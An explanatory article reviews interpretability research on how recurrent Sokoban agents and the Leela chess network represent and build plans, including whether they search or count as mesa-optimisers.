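In another 200 levels with a corridor like the one described above, the agent failed every time unless it had thinking time. Editing either the box label or the agent label at the mouth of the corridor could make it solve such levels without that time. Because these edits improved the agent's play, their effect is harder to attribute to a general disturbance. In layer 2, editing the agent label worked well, but editing the box label worked no better than using random weights. In layer 3, the box label worked much better than the agent label. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between routes in or just after layer 2.

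### Why edits worked less often on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the hard Boxoban levels. Their probes used the combined memory and output of all three layers, which came to 192 numbers for each square. The box probe reached an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The agent probe reached an F1 score of 72.3%. Its task may have been slightly harder because it predicted the direction in which the agent would leave a square, which Bush and colleagues had found harder to read than the direction from which the agent enters.

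Their method of editing was also different. Adding fixed weights changes the activations by the same amount whether or not the network already favours the new direction. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level α. If h stands for the activations and p for the probe's weights, the edited activations are

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

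They also set the scores for the other labels to zero, then checked whether the agent's action changed to match the edit. Edits with the box probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases on average, and edits with the agent probe in 7.1%.

Many of the failed box edits would have pushed a box somewhere unhelpful, such as against a wall from which the agent would later have to remove it. To allow for this, Taufeeque and colleagues also report a best case, in which they try all three alternative directions and count a success if the agent follows any of them without an obvious deadlock. The success rates rise to 82.5% for the box probe and 20.7% for the agent probe. But three attempts would raise the success rate anyway. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time, and the same calculation for the agent probe gives about 20%. So we can't conclude from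 the higher rates alone that deadlocks caused the failures.

The two studies differ most on edits to the agent's own route, which succeeded in over 90% of cases for Bush and colleagues and 7.1% for Taufeeque and colleagues. These figures measure different things. Bush and colleagues edited several squares at every step, on levels with a second route that also led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the label of the agent's current square to an arbitrary direction, on levels where most alternatives are bad. In the small test level with two equally good routes, their agent probe did steer the agent reliably. They say their more precise method was necessary to see any effect on hard levels, so the lower figures don't mean that their editing method was worse.

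The effect of editing the plan also depends on what the agent is doing at the time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later studied the same network and found that individual channels of its memory (one number per square) encode the plan, so they could edit those directly. Changing the channels for box movement redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, and changing those for agent movement did so in 53.2%. They attribute the lower figure to including cases where the agent was pushing a box, because the agent-movement channels affect the action only when it isn't. These channels should therefore matter in Bush and colleagues' agent-route levels, where the agent walks to the boxes. The rise from 20.7% with the earlier agent probe to 53.2% also suggests that the probe was a poor tool for editing, and that its low score underestimated how much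 the network relies on information about the agent's planned movement.

Edits that imposed a bad plan rarely had a lasting effect. In an almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box probe to force a roundabout route. The agent followed it for the four steps they kept editing, then computed a shorter route and took that. The network seems to keep revising its plan as the agent moves instead of carrying out a stored one.

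### Are the probes reading by-products?

Information that a probe can read from the network can still be a by-product that doesn't drive the agent's moves, as with the probe for the agent's next box. Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar with a probe for the target where the agent would next put a box. The probe had an F1 score of 54.3%, but editing its prediction changed the agent's action to match in only 4.6% of cases.

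In a DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues could read box labels well with probes in layers 6, 7 and 8, and slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6. But edits to box routes worked much better in layer 6. They conclude that the network represents the box plan in several layers but changes it in only one. The copies in later layers may serve some other purpose, or none. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layer's copy of the plan affects the agent's moves.

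The objection is hard to sustain for the box plan in a DRC(3,3). Two groups edited the plan in separately trained networks, using different methods and different kinds of level, and in both cases the agent often followed the edited plan. Taufeeque and colleagues later added evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. They repeatedly erased what the plan channels had stored from earlier computation, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the remaining channels. There are more plan channels than other channels (59 against 37), but erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

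The probes may capture only part of what the network uses, or a slightly distorted version of it. Bush and colleagues chose their two labels by hand, and a different choice might have given a misleading picture. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides a check on this. Du and Chung gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans. Without access to the web or the earlier findings, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings from the original study over three runs. They usually found similar labels to probe for but did less well at using them to steer the agent.

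This isn't an independent replication. Chung co-authored the original study, which may also have been in the training data of the language models behind the research agents. But other systems built on some of the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, so memorization was probably not enough. Du and Chung think these systems did badly partly because they initially chose unsuitable things to probe for.

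### Boards larger than those in training

The DRC also relied on probes to solve human-made levels on larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the third layer encodes the agent's next action at every square of the board, and they trained four small probes, one for each direction, to read it. To choose a single action, they combined each probe's average output, its highest output and the share of squares where it predicted its direction. They fitted this combination on 3,000 ordinary levels to imitate the original output layer, and it chose the same action about 78% of the time on medium levels not used for fitting.

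This rough substitute solved 19% of the levels that exceeded ten squares in only one dimension and some of those that exceeded ten in both. The agent also failed more than half of the human-made levels that fit within ten by ten, so size was not the only difficulty. It solved 87% of a collection made for children but only one of 40 levels in a harder collection called XSokoban, or two with 128 thinking steps.

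The probes read only the next action, so these results do not test the stored plan directly. But they show that the recurrent core computes useful moves on board sizes that were not used in training. A network that had learned to recognise whole ten-by-ten layouts would be unlikely to do this.

### Other networks and another game

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for plans in a DRC(1,1). The box probe reached an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels. It predicted the next few box moves well, but it predicted distant moves less well than the probe on the larger network did. The decoded plan still became longer and more accurate during thinking steps. They report no edits to this network, so the evidence that its plan drives its moves is indirect. Bush and colleagues edited a DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks, and could steer it in both types of level. Box routes were again harder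 to change than agent routes.

The ResNet is a more interesting comparison because it has no memory and must compute any plan afresh at each move. Both groups found readable plans in a ResNet, but they studied different ones and drew different conclusions. Taufeeque and colleagues used a ResNet with nine blocks of layers. A probe with access to all of them reached an F1 score of 84.5%, about as good as for the DRC, while the best probe on a single layer reached 63.9%. They infer that different layers compute different parts of the plan. As one would expect, the plan did not improve from one move to the next. In their introduction, they describe the plan in this network as causal, but the experiments they report for it measure only prediction.

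Bush and colleagues could read plans well from single layers of a 24-block ResNet. Their probes read the box labels more accurately up to about the tenth block and the agent labels up to about the sixteenth. They take this as a sign of something like step-by-step planning, with successive blocks serving the same role as the DRC's repeated ticks. They also edited the activations, which worked best in the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later ones. They explain that the network forms a rough plan in the first block and refines it afterwards. But an edit so close to the input may also have the same effect as changing the board, with the later layers responding as usual. Together, the two studies make it likely that a network without memory can form a plan in a single pass, but the evidence that this plan drives its moves is weaker than for the DRC.

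Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a game in which the agent eats food in a randomly generated maze while ghosts chase it. Probes could barely read the agent label from Sokoban, which covers the rest of the episode, in this network. After some experimenting, the researchers found they could read which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. It is unclear whether each cell also holds the direction of travel, because only probes that included neighbouring cells could read it well.

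The decoded routes often led to a pill or to a ghost that the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed during the game. The network may therefore plan as far as its next goal instead of a fixed number of steps. If so, the 16-step label only approximates what the network represents. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. They tried more than one label before finding one that worked. They also did not edit the activations, so nobody has shown that these routes influence where the agent goes.

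## How does the Sokoban network build its plan, and is that search?

Successful edits show that a plan drives the agent's moves, but they don't show how the network produced it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of one trained DRC(3,3) in *Interpreting learned search*. This preprint is an earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their explanation is incomplete, but it traces the plan from the board image to the next move in enough detail to ask whether the network searches.

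### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers outputs 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of these numbers, taken across all squares, forms a map called a *channel*, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by eye and grouped them by what their activations seemed to represent.

| Group | Channels | Meaning of a high activation at a square |
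|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | the agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | a mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

The groups for box movement, agent movement and combined paths make up the 59 *path channels*. If a box-right channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The plan is therefore the same kind of map of arrows that the probes decoded by adding up information from these channels.

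To check their labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the agent's later moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions correlated at 0.66 with the real activations. Without the later moves, the correlation stayed below 0.2, so these channels contain information about the future that isn't simply visible on the board.

A square sometimes needs more than one arrow, such as when one box has to cross it going right and a second box has to cross it later going down. The network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps and 10 to 50 steps ahead, respectively. The long-term down channel is active at the square well before the first box arrives. It keeps sending a signal to the short-term down channel, but the active short-term right channel blocks that signal by keeping a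 gate closed. Once the agent has pushed the first box across, the short-term right channel becomes inactive, the gate opens, and the arrow for the second box moves into the short-term down channel.

The network seems to carry most of its plan from one move to the next through its outputs h, which each layer reads again at the next tick, although the design of an LSTM would suggest that the memory c carries it. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced c with its average value at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by only 21%. When they did the same to h, the agent solved no levels.

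### How a route grows from both ends

The network builds its routes with *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how much each square's neighbours contribute to its new activation.

The first pieces of a route come from the encoder. Its two layers are linear, so the researchers could combine them with the weights that follow into a single 9×9 filter. In a typical box-right channel, this filter activates squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. The network therefore starts with a short piece of route leading away from each box and another leading into each target.

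*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the pieces. In the box-right channel, one kernel passes activation from a square to its right-hand neighbour, which extends the route forward from a box. Another passes activation to the left, which extends the route backward from a target. Turning kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, so a route going right can continue downwards. The weights for going straight are larger, so routes tend to turn only where they can't continue straight.

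Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as a transition model, a model of what each action leads to. For example, the forward kernel encodes the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Each kernel reaches only one square, but several layers have channels for the same direction and pass the route to each other, so the route can grow by several squares per move. On a 20×20 level, the routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

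On their own, the kernels would extend a route through targets and walls. The researchers traced the contributions to one box-right channel and found that activation spreads onto the target's square, where the encoder and the channels that mark targets cancel it with a negative contribution. The encoder also registers the new position of the agent or box and subtracts activation there, which removes arrows for moves the agent has already made.

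At a wall, the activation can become strongly negative, because this network's output gate ranges from −1 to 1, unlike a standard LSTM's, and is negative at walls. The extension kernels spread negative activation as well as positive, so the negative activation travels back along the route that led to the wall and weakens that route square by square. This *pruning* takes the place of backtracking, in which an ordinary search program returns to its last choice and tries something else.

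Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate pruning with a route that grows backwards from the target on the 20×20 level. At a junction, the route continues straight up because the weights for going straight are larger. It meets a wall, turns left and runs into a second wall. Negative activation then spreads back towards the junction, the arrow there fades, and a route that turns left at the junction replaces it. This route eventually meets the one growing from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the pruning stopped and the network planned a route straight through the wall.

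Where two routes leave the same square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other. The stronger channel increasingly suppresses the weaker one until only one direction remains. Long-term channels don't take part in this *winner-takes-all* competition, so the network can store a plan for later without the current one erasing it.

The result is a set of routes for the boxes, but the agent still has to reach each box. Other kernels copy each planned push into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind the box to push it. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box. Four next-action channels pick out the arrow at the agent's current square, four more spread it across the whole board, and the output layer reads the move from these last four.

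### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a box can start towards its target by going right or down. The route to the right has one open square and then a wall. The route down is open and takes three pushes. The following is a simplification with invented numbers and one activation per square, whereas the real network has several channels for each direction, three layers and gates. At each tick, all the activations change at once by these rules:

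- A square keeps its activation and adds half the activation of each neighbouring square on the same route.
- At the box's square, each direction also loses half the activation of the other.
- When a route reaches the wall, the activation there becomes −1 and stays at that value.
- No activation can exceed 1.

The box starts both routes, with a slight preference for going right, and the target starts the last square of the route down.

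| Tick | Right: box's square | Right: next square | Right: wall | Down: box's square | Down: next square | Down: square before target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.18 | −1 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.39 | −0.07 | −1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.38 | −1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |

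At tick 1, the two halves of the route down meet and begin to strengthen each other. The route to the right reaches the wall at tick 2, but it is still stronger at the box's square at tick 3, because the negative activation moves back only one square per tick. The route down overtakes it at tick 4 and then suppresses what is left of it. An agent that had to move at tick 2 would push the box the wrong way, but waiting two more ticks would let it push correctly. A pause may help the real agent in the same way.

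### How well the explanation holds up

The ablation described earlier, which erased what groups of channels had stored from previous steps, supports the claim that the path channels contain the plan. But erasing the other channels also lowered the solve rate somewhat, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some of the unlabelled ones contain heuristics that matter on harder levels.

They also edited channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, and edits to the box- and agent-movement channels together worked 88.1% of the time. For box movement alone, the new labels steered the agent little better than the earlier probe at its best, by a margin about as large as the uncertainty in the two figures. The main advantage of the new labels is that researchers can use them to trace how the plan arises.

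Taufeeque and colleagues tested pruning on 512 levels. They picked out moments when an arrow lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative. They then reran the step with the neighbour's activation made positive. This prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to short-term channels also becoming negative for other reasons, such as winner-takes-all. The test shows that negative activation often causes a nearby arrow to fade, but not how often the agent needs pruning to solve a level.

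The evidence for winner-takes-all comes from a level where a box can reach its target by going down then right or right then down. Both routes are visible in the activations at first, but within a few ticks only the down move remains active at the box's square, because its weights are slightly stronger. When the researchers set the kernels between the down and right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is convincing for that level, although a tie between two clear routes is also the easiest case for seeing such a mechanism.

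Larger boards tested whether the explanation could predict how to fix a failure. On a 40×40 version of the level with the two walls, the original network fails because its routes fade after 10 to 15 squares. That makes sense for weights trained on small boards, where routes never had to be longer. The researchers multiplied the kernels that carry the outputs h between ticks and between layers by 1.2. This kept the routes active for longer, and the agent solved the level. It also solved zigzag corridors up to 25×25, whereas the original network had failed from 16×16 upwards. The improvised readouts were therefore probably not the main reason for those earlier failures.

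However, the repair is fragile. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update h, so the network probably also depends on other channels to maintain a long route.

These findings all come from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban without a model would learn the same algorithm, because several groups independently trained such networks and got similar performance and a similar benefit from extra computation. They say they can't prove it, and the evidence is indirect, since different algorithms could produce the same behaviour. A different type of network may learn a different algorithm.

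Some of the agent's behaviour also remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, then returns to the first to save steps, and the researchers can't say how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle slightly, or moving the agent by one square, can change which route the agent chooses even when the best route stays the same.

### Does the network compare plans?

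Bush and colleagues had already proposed that their DRC uses a form of *parallelised bidirectional search*. Bidirectional search works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two meet, which often takes much less computation than searching from one end. In the maps they decoded, routes grew from both boxes and targets, several at a time. In some levels, the decoded plan changed from an obvious route to a longer one that worked, or from one pairing of boxes and targets to another. They took these changes as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans.

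The kernels confirm that the network grows routes from both ends. But the decoded maps can improve without the network comparing plans. It could keep a single route and repair it wherever the route meets an obstacle, and the maps might look much the same.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by their definition. They had seen the network change its plan, but had not found two plans present at the same time or any mechanism for choosing between them. The thinking time a level required was also only weakly related to the effort A\* needed to solve it.

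The researchers also looked for values assigned to individual plans. The DRC produces an estimate of future reward, called the critic, which is used in training but not needed to choose moves. Probes that read a whole layer predicted this estimate almost perfectly, explaining 97.7% to 99.7% of its variance. Probes that read single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers found no sign in their outputs of separate values for separate plans. Averaging the activations over the board before applying the probe worked nearly as well as reading the whole layer. The probes probably relied on an indirect count of the squares the agent was going to visit, since this almost determines the remaining reward.

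In the level with two equal routes, the activations represent competing plans at the same time, and a mechanism selects one of them. The earlier box probe may have hidden such competition, since it outputs only the most likely direction for each square. This result also makes the mismatch with A\* less surprising. A\* examines positions one after another, whereas the DRC extends all its routes at once, so its planning time should depend more on how long the routes are.

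Whether the network *evaluates* its plans is harder to settle. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activations in the path channels work like a value function, which rates how good a situation or plan is. Positive activation spreads along a promising route, negative activation spreads back from a dead end, and the network settles on the route with the stronger activation. But if "value" only means whatever makes the network settle on a route, the claim is true almost by definition, since every network that settles on one route would have a value function. For the claim to say more than that, the activation has to track something about the plan's outcome.

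The network clearly tracks whether a route runs into a wall, but not how long the route is, even though each step reduces the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with both routes already in its activations, each missing its last two squares. The two routes connected at the same time, and the network chose the longer one, apparently because its last stretch reached the target with stronger activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one because it connected first.

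In ordinary play, the first route to connect is usually also the shortest, because routes grow at a limited speed. The network's preference for short routes thus seems to come from timing rather than from comparing lengths. Breadth-first search similarly explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on, until a path reaches the goal. It finds a shortest path without comparing complete paths. Nearly all computer scientists would call it a search algorithm, but it fits poorly with a definition that requires selecting the plan with the highest value.

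The three conditions in the definition of search therefore need separate answers:

| Condition for search | Evidence in the DRC | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generates several plans | Two routes for one box are active at the same time | Seen most clearly in a level built for the purpose |
| Evaluates their predicted outcomes | Obstacles send negative activation back along a route | Tracks feasibility, not length |
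| Selects the plan with the highest value | The stronger direction suppresses the weaker one | Often favours the first route to connect |

On a generous reading, the DRC meets all three criteria when it finds a route for a single box. The hypothetical maze agent that blocks dead ends does not, because it never has a second route to reject. On a strict reading, the DRC fails the last two criteria, because no part of the known mechanism assigns each route a value that reflects its full consequences.

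A more serious gap appears at the level of the whole puzzle. Search programs for Sokoban usually represent complete positions, with the player and all the boxes, and consider how each push changes them. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the DRC has no such unified representation and considers each box separately. As a result, on one level in the 2024 paper, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out. Sokoban is hard largely because boxes get in each other's way, so a search for good solutions would have to compare different orders of pushes. The network can often find a good order, as its results on medium levels show, but the known mechanisms don't explain how. It may compare orders in channels that nobody has labelled, or it may rely on heuristics that strengthen some routes and weaken others.

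### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues called the DRC a mesa-optimiser in *Pacing Outside the Box*, their 2024 summary of the behavioural research, before most of this evidence was available. A reader replied that Hubinger and colleagues count a system as a mesa-optimiser only if it searches internally. In their own paper from that year, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network did, so the label made sense only in their looser use of the term.

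An earlier project at the same organisation, FAR AI, used a similarly low threshold. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a real network that solves mazes in much the same way as the hypothetical agent. The paper classes the network as technically a learned optimiser because it can connect any two points, but considers its range of goals too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems.

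In the 2025 preprint, Taufeeque and colleagues went further and answered "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They pointed to the network's planning process and what they called its learned value function. They noted that this function leaves out the training reward's penalty for each step, and described the difference as benign.

Taufeeque and colleagues have since become more careful in how they describe the search. The preprint's title refers to "a transition model and value function", and its text describes the DRC as performing bidirectional search. In the published abstract, they write that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model", call the algorithm "bidirectional planning-like", and no longer mention a value function. The narrower wording fits the evidence better, because the kernels describe how a pushed box moves but not everything else that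 determines whether a push is possible or wise.

In their talk at the 2026 conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. They conclude that they can identify "sort of a value function" and that the network is still a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

Under the looser definition, this is reasonable. The network works out routes to a goal and acts on them, and nobody programmed it to do so. The stricter definition by Hubinger and colleagues also requires an internal objective against which the network scores its options. The best candidate in the DRC is its representation of the targets, since routes grow backwards from them. But a marked target only specifies where a route should end, and doesn't score one route against another. The critic does estimate future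 reward, but the network doesn't appear to use that estimate to choose between routes.

A useful experiment would be to edit the channels that mark targets so that they mark an empty square. If the agent then planned sensible routes to that square and pushed boxes onto it, despite earning no reward, researchers could identify and change the network's goal separately from its means of reaching it. This would be much stronger evidence for an internal objective than the strength of the network's path activations, though it would not show whether the network compares whole solutions.

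## Does the Leela chess network look ahead?

The Sokoban agents trained on hundreds of thousands of generated levels. Chess has no level generator, because its rules are fixed and games normally begin from the same position. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, instead gets varied training data from *self-play*, in which it plays against itself and soon reaches new positions. To keep the games from repeating, it adds random noise to the probabilities it assigns to moves and picks its moves partly by chance, especially in the opening.

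Leela's network also learns from a different source. The Sokoban agents learned from reward alone, but Leela's network learned to match the results of an explicit search. In self-play, the program chooses each move by *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which explores possible continuations from the current position. The network guides this search with two outputs: a policy, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains how the search combines them. For each possible move, the search records the policy's probability p, the number of visits so far n, and the average value v of the positions it has evaluated after that move. At each step down the tree, it follows the move with the highest

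$$v + \frac{c\,p\,\sqrt{T}}{1+n},$$

where T is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result travels back up the path, changing sign at each move because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

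The search gradually concentrates its visits on the best moves, and the policy learns to match each move's share of the visits. For example, if the search visits one move 700 times and another 300 times, the policy's targets for them are 70% and 30%.

Leela's developers used supervised learning to train the network that Jenner and colleagues studied to match the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network. The search algorithm had perfect knowledge of the rules, and training on its results may itself explain any look-ahead in the network. Unlike the DRC, the network is therefore not a model-free agent.

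After training, the policy can choose moves without search, computing a probability for each move in a single pass. Jenner and colleagues studied it this way, as did Cruz, so any look-ahead they found must happen inside the network. It also plays well this way. A bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below those of the best humans but far above those of most amateurs.

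### How the network represents the board

The policy network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It has 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million weights, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives about 95 million. A language model splits text into small units called tokens, and Leela's network treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. Every layer represents each square as a list of 768 numbers.

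Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a number, called an attention entry, that determines how much information passes from one square to the other. Each head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, and the whole network has about 1.5 million.

At the output, the score for a move depends only on the activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (its *target square*). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the activations at those moves' squares, so they looked there. The designers also supplied some of the geometry of chess by listing, in the input for each square, the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, ignoring any pieces in between.

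The network has a fixed number of layers and no memory between moves, so researchers can't give it thinking steps. It normally receives the current position and the seven before it. Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further to ignore the previous positions so that they could alter boards without inventing a matching history.

### Which positions the researchers tested

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning move and comes with a *principal variation*, the best line of play for both sides. They counted each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

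In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4. The first move gives up the knight, so it looks bad unless one considers the rook move.

They filtered the puzzles with the help of a much weaker Leela network, a convolutional network with only 390,000 weights. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

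- the weak network gave no more than 10% to any move that the player has to find;
- Leela's main network gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line is close to forced.

This left 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40.

For activation patching, they also needed a *corrupted* copy of each puzzle, with a small change that spoils the winning move. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept those that cut the main network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's odds for it. They discarded changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often gave the player another piece to capture. From the rest, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. In the example, the change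 affects h6, a square on the file that the rook needs.

### What the network stores about the third move

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the corrupted copy into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. They measured how much each patch lowered the *log odds* of the winning move, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that move.

In layer 10, overwriting the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. If the winning move had a probability of 50% before, its log odds were 0, and they are now −1.88. The new probability is

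$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13%. For comparison, the researchers excluded the corrupted square and the target squares of the first and third moves, and took whichever of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle. The average was 0.55, which would lower the probability from 50% to only 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because it sets one square chosen in advance against the best of 61.

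The important square also changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is the corrupted square (h6 in the example), in middle layers the third move's target (h4), and in late layers the first move's target (g6). One would expect this if the network first computed how the change affects the rook on h4 and then used the result to evaluate the knight move.

One attention head seems to carry out part of the last step. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention entry moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a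 much smaller effect.

The researchers also found heads that could help work out the consequences of the third move. These *piece-movement heads* connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspection, out of 360 heads. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could show what the rook would attack from its new square.

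To test this, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's target square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move. In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect. This result is probably the most specific of the causal results, because the effect depends on which piece will make the future move. The test covers only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, where the third move has consequences left to work out.

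The probe gives more direct evidence about what the third move's square contains. It has the same mathematical form as an attention entry. Let h_y be the activations at square y, and let t₁ and t₃ be the target squares of the first and third moves. The probe predicts t₃ with

$$\Pr(t_3=y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V h_{t_1}+c\right),$$

where training sets the matrices U and V and the number c, and softmax turns the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then predicts where the piece starts. Accuracy peaks at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

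The 92% figure would be too high for ordinary positions, because the filters kept only puzzles in which the reply was nearly forced and the network would find the third move once it reached that position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats these tests on the original network, without the extra training and with the full game history. It reports the same pattern of patching effects and a probe accuracy of 90% on 23,601 solved puzzles, which were selected in much the same way. The extra training therefore did not create the effect.

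### Longer lines and competing moves

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line and found that the results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz labels puzzles by where the moves land, giving each new square the next number. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the third lands on a different square. The table shows the results for three-move puzzles.

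| Pattern | Where the moves land | Effect of patching the third move's target | Most important heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | the reply lands on the first move's square | strongest | L12H12 |
| 123 | three different squares | weaker | none stands out |
| 122 | the third move lands on the reply's square | weakest | none stands out |
| 111 | all on one square | inseparable from the first move's | L11H10 and L11H13 |

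The fifth move shows a similar dependence, with the effects in the same order as for the third move. Patching the fifth move's target has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent answers each of the player's first two moves by moving to the same square. It has almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square of the opponent's last reply. Cruz suggests that the network applies the same mechanism at different depths, which would be more efficient than learning separate rules for each depth.

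This is plausible, but the order may also partly reflect the kinds of moves involved. A sacrifice makes sense only because of the move that follows it, whereas recapturing a piece is often an obvious move that gives the network little information about which first move is best. L12H12 also doesn't behave as the hypothesis predicts in 12334 puzzles.

The seventh move is the player's fourth, counting the current one. Patching its target square has a small effect in most types of puzzle, and a probe predicts that square only slightly better than the same probe does on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move lies near the limit of the network's look-ahead. This part of the study uses 2,200 puzzles selected with looser filters, because long puzzles that meet the original conditions are rare.

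Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles selected from about four million. In each puzzle, the network gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and in both resulting lines it gives at least 70% to one reply and at least 70% to one follow-up. The two lines use different squares. Cruz excluded puzzles whose main line ends in checkmate because the network seems to handle checkmates differently.

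In puzzles with two lines, corrupting the square where either line's third move lands often raised the odds of the other line's first move. So the network seems to hold information about both continuations at the same time. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the four groups that Cruz plots contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

It is less clear whether the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's probability raises A's. The network could therefore score each first move separately, using information about the third move in its line, and compare them only at the output. L12H12 is consistent with this, because in these puzzles it seems to carry information within each line but not between them.

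Such a process could still count as search under a loose definition, since the network would represent several lines, score their first moves and favour the one with the highest score. A stricter definition would also require each score to reflect where its line leads, which Cruz's experiment does not test.

### Could the network be recognising patterns?

Jenner and colleagues selected their puzzles to favour look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position. This is a reasonable way to show that a mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how often the network relies on it. The filters also raised the share of puzzles whose first and second moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%, probably because the weak network is bad at finding sacrifices.

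On the remaining 17%, most effects are in the same direction but weaker. The exception is L12H12, where zeroing the 4,095 other entries does more damage than zeroing the entry between the first and third moves. This head may therefore be specialised for sacrifices rather than for looking ahead in general.

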